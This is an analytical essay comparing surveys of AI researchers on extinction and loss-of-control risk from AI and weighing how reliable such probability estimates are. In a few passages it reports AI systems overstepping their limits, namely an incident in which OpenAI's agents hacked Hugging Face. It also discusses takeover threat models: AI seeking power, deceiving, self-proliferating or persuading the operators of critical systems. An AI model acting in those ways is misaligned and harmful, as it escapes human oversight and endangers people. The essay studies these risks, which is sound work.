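Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for HLMI, such as a 10% chance within ten years. To calculate the HLMI dates, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. That may not be a year anyone had in mind. If one respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2042 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

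The expected date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, a period that included OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in 2024.

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the 2024 survey, more than half a century after HLMI both times. This gap is puzzling because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Nobody knows why the gap is so large, and it is a good reason not to rely heavily on the date for either event.

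Some of the 2023 questions bear directly on the argument that humans could lose control of AI. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it is that I. J. Good's feedback loop is broadly right, meaning that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "even chance". But the median chance respondents gave of AI being vastly better than humans at every profession was only 10% two years after HLMI, rising to 60% after thirty years. That is much slower than Christiano fears, and it would leave more time to correct mistakes.

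Respondents also rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking "actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance. Many researchers therefore seem to accept that AI will be very capable without being convinced that it will try to take control, and much of the takeover argument depends on that step.

Only 20% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

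### What changed in December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio. The Czech site smartmania.cz also dates the release to September. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the six venues in 2023 and got 2,052 responses. It then removed respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but that can't be right because the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

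On the general extinction question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers from all 1,489 people who responded to any of the three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%. Of those people, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median on the general version doubled in a little over a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People asked for a rough probability tend to pick round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general version already said 10% or more, so the median would reach 10% if only about 3% more of them did. Pooling the three versions for 2023 in the same way gives about 47% who said at least 10%, compared with 51% in 2024. This increase is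 modest, and some of it may be because different people answered.

AI systems have since given a similar number. The 2026 paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question. The paper warns that the models were probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls of experts, so their answers aren't independent support for the survey.

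Respondents worried more about misinformation than about extinction. AI Impacts gave them a list of scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each one deserved. In 2024, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale. Between 69% and 72% were that concerned about worsening inequality, authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses. The figures were 46% and 43% for the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

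This supports critics who say that most researchers have other harms in mind when they worry about AI. But nearly half also thought that AI with badly set goals deserved serious concern, so the result doesn't show that researchers dismiss extreme risk. Grace and colleagues point out that in the 2023 version, a scenario could rank high because respondents thought it likely or because they thought it would be terrible, and the answers don't show which. A researcher who knows that deepfakes already exist and gives extinction a 10% chance could reasonably rank either one first.

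### High hopes and serious fears in the same person

Many researchers surveyed in 2023 saw both very good and very bad outcomes from AI as possible. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

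A typical optimist of this kind might give 25% to an extremely good outcome, 35% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 10% to an extremely bad one. She thinks good outcomes from AI are three times as likely as bad ones, but she also sees a 10% chance of something like human extinction.

By these figures, about a third of all respondents were optimistic about AI overall but gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Since 58% of all respondents gave it that much, optimists made up more than half of that group. In 2023, most AI researchers were optimistic and most also thought there was a real chance of catastrophe, at least if a 5% chance counts as real, so the first finding does not rebut the second.

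The survey therefore also gives only weak support to the view, held by Soares and Yudkowsky, that disaster is the default outcome. The typical respondent's view is much closer to the weaker claim that the odds of disaster are too high to ignore.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 of its survey respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% said "to a large extent" and 11% said "almost entirely". A researcher could hold this view and still give extinction a 5% chance, if she thinks the public is afraid of the wrong things. But the survey can't easily be read as an endorsement of the public warnings.

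### More safety research

The mildest proposal in the AI Impacts survey, that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now, also has the broadest support. The share of respondents who answered "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024.

The increase is more impressive than it looks, because respondents were judging the current level of safety research, which grew a great deal over those years. Someone who wanted a little more of it in 2016 might well have been satisfied by 2024, yet a larger share of researchers wanted more.

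But the question didn't require respondents to say whether the money should come from other AI research, including their own. It also defined safety research broadly, as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making them more capable. Research on biased hiring software would count, so someone who sees no risk of extinction from AI could still sincerely answer "much more".

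A narrower question gives a better idea of support for work on alignment. AI Impacts showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Wiener's bottle factory is an example of the same problem. In 2023, 54% called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think working on it *today* was more valuable than working on other problems, which is a real reservation about doing the research early. Some may expect the problem to become easier to study once the relevant systems exist, as Pachocki does, and others may think their own field matters just as much.

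A 2019 survey by a partly different team found similar support for safety research in general. Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 took part. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that about two-thirds thought AI safety should have a higher priority, very close to ESPAI's figures for 2022 and 2023. The surveys aren't fully independent, because Zhang also helped write the paper on ESPAI's first round and both surveys drew on the same two conferences. But the similar results show that the finding doesn't depend on one questionnaire or one year.

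Grace and colleagues report that the 2019 respondents also gave a lower median chance of an "extremely bad" result from HLMI, at 2% compared with 5% in every ESPAI round from 2016 to 2023. The 2019 respondents still wanted more safety research, which suggests that support for it doesn't depend on thinking disaster is likely. That makes sense, since research costs much less than a halt and a 2% chance of extinction would still be an enormous risk.

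### No agreement on how fast to go

There is no such majority for slowing down. AI Impacts asks which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% chose faster progress, 29% the current pace and 34% slower progress. (The shares add up to 97%.)

In 2023, 39% had chosen faster, 27% current and 35% slower. The faster group then shrank a little and the slower group stayed about the same size, but the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

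Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't need to worry that slowing down would let careless rivals get ahead. Even so, only about a third preferred a slower pace. Like the company heads, these researchers can believe in the risk without agreeing on what to do about it.

These opinions are now almost two years old. The respondents answered 19 months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and before most of the progress on long tasks that Christiano describes. Earlier rounds give some reason not to assume that they would be more worried today. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier, yet the mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

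The survey also provides little information about the people who work most closely with the newest systems. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. If Marks is right that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried than junior ones, the people missing from the sample may be more alarmed than the people in it. But that is a guess, because nobody has surveyed company staff this way.

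There are signs that opinion has shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, far above the 34% who preferred slower progress in 2024. The events of 2026 may well have changed people's minds. The gap may also arise because different people answered the two surveys, and because wanting frontier development to slow or stop is not quite the same as feeling most optimistic about a slower pace.

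## Why surveys of researchers disagree

In December 2024, 51% of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' extinction questions put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. Earlier that year, a team at University College London asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of those who answered named existential risk, the team's term for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Both results can be true, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about something else.

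### A probability and a foremost worry

The lower figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team collected author names from 43,325 AI papers posted on a preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024, picked 99,516 of those people at random, and emailed them in June 2024. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 of which included a written answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted these answers by hand under 51 headings, with up to three headings per answer.

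A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. If she sees AI spreading false information every day, she might well answer "fake news" to the UCL team's question. She would then count toward AI Impacts' 51% but not UCL's 3.4%.

Even safety specialists separate how large a risk is from whether it needs more work. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety gave a median chance of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers also asked whether people working on such risks should put more or less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. On average the group leaned slightly towards less, while 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on stopping people from using AI to seize power. The group still feared misaligned AI, but many thought extra effort would do more good elsewhere.

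The UCL question also produced low percentages for nearly every worry. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, while misinformation got 8.8%, job losses 7.1%, bias 4.5% and privacy 4.0%. The 3.4% for extinction therefore doesn't show that researchers don't care about it. When the same survey let people pick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% picked misinformation and 65% picked the use of personal data without consent, Tech Brew (2025) reports.

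Sorting the answers also took judgement. Besides existential risk, the team had headings for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). All five add up to 12%, but an answer could count under several headings, so the share who named at least one of them is between 4% and 12%. Some of those answers have little to do with extreme risk, such as "I think the most interesting one is AGI." But the team might well have put an answer about terrorists building a virus with AI under malicious use, which isn't included in the 12%.

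In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. But she also writes in the subtitle that the survey suggests researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat, and a question about people's single greatest worry can't show that.

Some answers count against the worried researchers. One person who wrote about malicious use added that a superintelligent AI going rogue did not worry them at all. Hype was the main worry for 5.1% of respondents. Answers also varied with whether people thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. Among those who did, about 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with about 1% and 10% among those who didn't.

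O'Donovan's team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. That fits poorly with the team's finding that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, though the team didn't define AGI, so people may have had quite different machines in mind. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. But according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, researchers thought it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits.

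The UCL survey is good evidence that extinction isn't the first thing most AI researchers think about. Finding out whether they rule it out requires asking them how likely they think it is, as AI Impacts did.

### Different people, different catastrophes

Three newer polls seem to offer a way to settle the matter, but each of them measured something else again.

The largest of these surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a Delphi procedure, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. It surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts judged how likely various levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, were over the next five years.

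"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. A cyberattack that cost banks $150 billion and killed nobody would count. The experts estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on this scale.

The panel rated AI with dangerous capabilities as the most severe risk and gave it a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. This category covers abilities such as deception, hacking and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from criminals, misaligned systems or a malfunction. It includes part of the risk of loss of control, which isn't named separately in the top five and accounts for an unknown share of the 21.5%. The other four risks were competition between developers (16.6%), weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information.

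The panel's numbers look rather high when taken together. Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be above 70% (1 − 0.95²⁴). The implied total is lower because the risks overlap; an AI-designed virus, for example, falls under at least two of them. Still, people who rate 24 risks one at a time may give each a higher probability than they would if they had to consider the total. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not as frequencies checked against events.

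The safety leaders are the most heavily selected group, and some readers objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook. None of the 59 gave a figure below 5%, and the highest was 95%. Their question didn't mention AI either, and one respondent wrote that most of the probability came from things like nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

The news site Cybernews ran the most recent poll, of 103 researchers, between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning could qualify, even if it had not been peer-reviewed. Of those who answered, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow development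 of the most advanced systems. This is probably the newer survey that Sandle describes, in which more than half wanted frontier development slowed or stopped.

This poll was taken after the Hugging Face hack, but it is too small to be strong evidence. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points. The 9.7% who expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect were ten people. The error could be much larger if people with certain views were more likely to respond, so the poll can't show that opinion has changed since 2024.

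| Who answered | When | What the organisers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,718 authors of AI preprints (UCL) | June–July 2024 | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| 1,489 authors at six leading venues (ESPAI) | December 2024 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 51% gave at least 10% |
| 272 experts (Delphi panel) | Late 2025 | Chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks within five years | 21.5% for the most severe risk |
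| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median of 25% |
| 103 authors of AI papers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | Whether self-improving AI could plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% said very plausible |

Different groups can disagree a lot even when asked the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares two polls that used the wording of the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

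### If worried researchers answer more often

About 90% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to a survey in 2024 never replied. If their views differ from those of the people who answered, the survey has non-response bias. When Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, summarised the previous round for an online forum, one reader objected that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey.

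Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose worried researchers are *r* times as likely to answer as everyone else. If a share *q* of the respondents is worried, then the share of all invited researchers who are worried is:

*q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*))

If worried researchers are *r* times as likely to answer a survey as unworried ones, each unworried respondent represents *r* times as many invited people as each worried respondent. When *r* is 3, an observed 40% who are worried corresponds to a true share of 18%, and an observed 51% corresponds to 26%.

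Suppose AI Impacts invites 20,000 researchers, of whom 5,150 are worried. About 20% of the worried researchers answer, which gives 1,020 replies, but only 6.6% of the other 14,850 do, which gives 980. Even if everyone answers honestly and the replies are counted correctly, the survey will report that 51% of its 2,000 respondents are worried, compared with about 26% of those invited.

The bias could also run the other way. If worried researchers were half as likely as others to answer, perhaps because they are busy or don't trust surveys, the true share would be 68% rather than 51%.

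But non-response can't explain the whole gap between AI Impacts' figure and UCL's. In 2024 about 760 people told AI Impacts that the chance was 10% or more. Even if nobody who didn't reply was worried, that is 3.8% of the 19,874 people invited, slightly more than UCL's 3.4%. The two figures must differ partly because the teams asked different questions.

UCL's survey had a lower response rate than AI Impacts', so any doubts about AI Impacts' survey based on its response rate also apply to UCL's. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15% in 2023, and 14% of the people it invited reached the last question. O'Donovan's team at UCL reports a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of the people invited finished it, and the team analysed the answers of 4.3%. The team did not pay participants and sent two reminders.

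The formula needs a value for *r*, and nobody has measured it. AI Impacts has some indirect evidence that it isn't large:

- Few people left when they reached the questions about extinction. Even if the 5% who dropped out in 2023 were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question, the median would still have been 5%.
- In 2022 AI Impacts sent out invitations with different logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its alarm about AI. Response rates hardly differed, though Grace says that this was not a careful experiment.
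- The known differences between groups pull in both directions. Women answered about two-thirds as often as average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also answered less often, but they gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment.

The first point covers only people who opened the survey, and most non-respondents probably never did. AI Impacts' best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which meant that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had barely considered the issue are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey in order to warn people about it.

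This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5% median. It is less useful for the 51% figure, which comes from the next round, when fewer people replied. It is also a problem for AI Impacts, because an estimate from someone who can't remember thinking about a question is weak evidence.

Another survey of experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. AI Impacts' results weakly suggest the same pattern, since people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Neither result shows whether learning the arguments causes concern or results from it.

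Some researchers decline to take part because of their views. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they weren't participating, and only 12 did. Two feared what the survey would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI or less attention for "systemic problems". AI Impacts guesses that such objectors make up at most 10% of non-respondents. If all of them would have put the chance of extinction below 10%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the share giving at least a 10% chance would fall from 51% to about 46%. That is a modest correction, but 12 replies are very weak evidence for it.

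Together, these checks make it hard to believe that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer in 2023. But they could easily have missed a smaller bias, and AI Impacts accepts that some probably remains.

### How wording changes the answers

Some of the disagreement comes from framing effects, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is worded. The most striking example in AI Impacts' surveys is the gap between the expected dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns *tasks*, and for machines that can do every *occupation*. The gap was 56 years in 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it.

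The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations goes back to the first survey round, in 2016. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that round's "strikingly later estimates" for full automation. Asking about occupations instead of tasks can move a forecast date by half a century, so a change of wording might also change a 5% estimate of the chance of extinction.

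Wording had a much smaller effect on risk estimates within AI Impacts' own surveys, since every wording in 2023 gave a median of 5% or 10%. But the median was higher for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI than for extinction from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely.

Different people answered the two versions, and the share who gave at least 10% differed by only four percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. Or naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

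Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the problem goes beyond the questions' wording. He was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects in particular to questions that tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist, because not every researcher accepts that it will. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before giving a number.

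Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complains that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Dietterich is right that the assumption matters, since 24% of UCL's respondents rejected the inevitability of AGI, but it affects only some of the questions. The extinction question behind the 51% figure doesn't mention HLMI, so a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible can answer 0%. AI Impacts also says that half of its respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

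Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. A respondent who pictures an engineered virus and one who pictures people slowly handing over power may both write 10%, and nobody can tell their answers apart. Grace's modest defence is that many people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to show that this is false.

Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives extinction risks a high priority. AI Impacts replies that it spends much of its survey budget on paying respondents to reduce bias, and that funding for this work has been easy to find without pleasing anyone. The UCL team also has a point of view, and ends its paper by urging policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of "speculating on future potential risks". Each team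 asked questions that suit its outlook, which is a good reason to read both surveys.

Finally, people who write 5% may not mean 5%. Few people have practice with very small probabilities, and asking for a percentage encourages them to answer in whole numbers. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than when people gave percentages.

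AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. The higher answers are even harder to explain this way, and in 2024 a quarter of respondents wrote 25% or more. AI Impacts also says it knows of only one experiment that has found the effect. The lightning example may have lowered answers just as a percentage box raises them, so the lower numbers aren't necessarily closer to what respondents believe. AI Impacts could test whether the format matters by giving half of its next respondents a "1 in X" box.

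### Asking the people inside the companies

None of these polls reached a proper sample of the people who build frontier AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers on a different subject, recommends that future studies focus on those who develop frontier systems. In the UCL survey, 23% of respondents worked in industry or government. Karanam reports that academics and industry researchers named existential risk about equally often, and that industry researchers were more likely to say the public worries too much. But Karanam's "industry" category includes any company that employs someone who writes AI papers, and most such companies have never trained a frontier model.

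In a survey of company staff, a high response rate would matter more than a large sample. Suppose 51% of respondents again gave extinction at least a 10% chance. With a 10% response rate, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on the views of the people who didn't answer. With an 80% response rate, it would be between 41% and 61%. Outsiders would therefore learn more from a survey that followed up with 300 randomly chosen employees until 240 answered than from one that emailed 20,000 people and got a 10% response, even after adding a sampling error of about six points to the smaller survey.

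Paying respondents more probably won't produce that response rate. AI Impacts once tried offering $100 instead of $50 and found that, if anything, fewer people answered. Engineers at frontier companies earn far more than academics and would care even less about the payment. The companies could let staff answer during working hours, and they would have to provide a complete staff list so that somebody could draw a random sample. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be well placed to draw it.

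Staff would also need to trust that their employer will never see their answers. Many own shares that could lose value if the results caused alarm, and the members of a six-person safety team are easy to identify. An outside group should therefore hold the data and publish nothing about small teams. Even then, some readers will suspect that the answers are marketing. According to smartmania.cz, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged that suspicion about herself when she spoke to Palisade, because Google DeepMind pays her.

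The questionnaire should ask separately about extinction and permanent disempowerment, and about loss of control and misuse, with an end date for each. It should also ask the same people what worries them most, since nobody has yet put both UCL's question and AI Impacts' question to one sample. Sceptics such as Dietterich should help write the questions, because people are less likely to refuse a survey they think is fair.

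Respondents should also state their seniority, whether they work on safety, and whether they have used unreleased models. That would test Marks's claim that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried, and show whether people who have seen the newest systems fear them more than colleagues who haven't. Academics should get the same questions in the same month. Otherwise, a gap between the two groups might only reflect what was in the news when each answered.

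## Whether researchers' estimates are evidence about the risk

Even a perfect survey of frontier-company staff would show only what they believe, which may not match the real danger. People can take a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain seriously because she has made thousands of forecasts and seen how each one turned out. No AI researcher has had that kind of practice predicting human extinction. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, says such estimates look like expert forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies".

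### No past cases, no tested model and no score

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case against these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic and conclude that none works for extinction.

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk by looking at past accidents among similar drivers. Which drivers count as similar is partly subjective, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, defends this method even for events that look unique. When people were forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but countries had withdrawn from other international agreements. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters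 have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these are very weak evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far doesn't help much either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that there are too few for a trend, and that any trend would describe today's technology and not the future systems people are worried about.

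A forecaster without past cases might still have a tested model. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid although nobody has seen one hit. They can extrapolate from records of thousands of small impacts to large ones, and they know roughly how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what companies and governments do, and nobody has a tested model of either.

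Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record on other events is weak evidence for her estimates of extreme risks. If someone who was very good at predicting elections announced an alien landing, they say, people would rightly ignore her record. They also compare two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Under a common scoring rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, they calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher. This is because the two differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and luck on all the other events outweighs that difference.

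Their calculation makes the problem look harder than it is, because it compares overall scores on two different sets of events. An examiner could instead take 2,000 events to which the cautious forecaster gave 1% and count how many happened. If about ten happened instead of the expected twenty, she is probably exaggerating the risk. But this only works for rare events with many cases to count, such as bankruptcies or floods, so extinction forecasts still can't be checked.

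The same scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, which encourages unsure forecasters to give high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They grant that there are reasons forecasters might guess too low, but think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

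### The 2022 tournament

Their main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with Tetlock among the organisers. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ended up like this:

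| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Because nobody can score an extinction forecast, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this encourages groupthink in later tournaments, since the published medians give everyone an obvious number to stay close to.

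Participants also gave reasons for their estimates. Some imagined AI persuading the people who run critical systems, or cooling the planet because computers work better in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Anyone might come up with these ideas after a little thought, and they don't explain why a person would estimate 3% instead of 0.3%.

### Guesses that policy can't avoid

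AI Impacts accepts that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate, since they disagree so widely, but replies that governments have to guess anyway. A minister who calls the probabilities unreliable and doesn't regulate AI companies is in effect assuming that the risk is small, without saying how small. Yann LeCun comes close to making this assumption explicit. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he calls any estimate of doom a wild guess, then says that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

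Narayanan and Kapoor have a version of the same problem. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, objected there that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident about what raises it either. This seems right, and it leaves them relying mainly on the burden of proof, which is a respectable political principle but doesn't show that the risk is low.

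Another reply is that disagreement among informed people already rules out confidence in safety. Somebody who is sure that the risk is below one in 10,000 has to believe that the median AI expert in the tournament overestimated it by a factor of 300, and the median superforecaster by a factor of nearly 40. Both could be that wrong, but it would take a good argument to show it. Pointing out that their estimates are guesses isn't enough, because a guess can be too low as well as too high.

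Still, a thousand estimates are no better than one if they all come from the same bias, so it matters what the researchers know. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* relays a point from Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that most worried insiders know very little about the fields in which they imagine the catastrophe happening. An engineer who trains frontier models can judge well how poorly her colleagues understand those models, but she is much less qualified to judge whether an engineered virus could reach every island in the Pacific. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, her estimate combines both judgements.

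The size of the estimate matters partly because people multiply it by the number of lives at stake. Taken literally, even the superforecasters' 0.38% means an expected loss of more than 30 million lives in today's population, which would justify almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. They don't object to preparing for rare disasters as such. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they agree with AI safety researchers that the world spends far too little on pandemics, and cite a 2019 warning that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Preparing adequately would have cost most countries $1–2 per person a year. But unlike AI catastrophes, there have been many pandemics to learn from.

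People also interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her estimate of doom was *only* 15%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, whereas nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks expert judgement may be the best evidence available but that policymakers needn't ask for it as a probability. An official learns more from "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, and we can't narrow it down" than from "3%".

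Six days after Coxon resigned, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) restated their alternative approach in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They propose identifying particular risks and defending against each one, starting with cyberattacks, and they reject the assumption that rogue agents are catastrophic in some general way that needs no further explanation. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they didn't respond directly to Hubinger's figure of more than 10%.

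They also admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Both beliefs were guesses about the future, even though neither was given as a percentage, and both were too reassuring. This is fairly good evidence for AI Impacts' point about implicit guesses.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check, because many of their dates have passed. In the 2016 round of ESPAI, researchers expected AI to be able to write a high-school history essay worth a high grade by about 2026, but chatbots could do it by 2023. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots were still much slower that year.

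The expected date of high-level machine intelligence shifted by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is a stronger reason to doubt the estimates. Either the researchers in 2022 had badly misjudged the field's direction, or those in 2023 overreacted to ChatGPT. We would not expect either mistake from people with reliable knowledge of the date.

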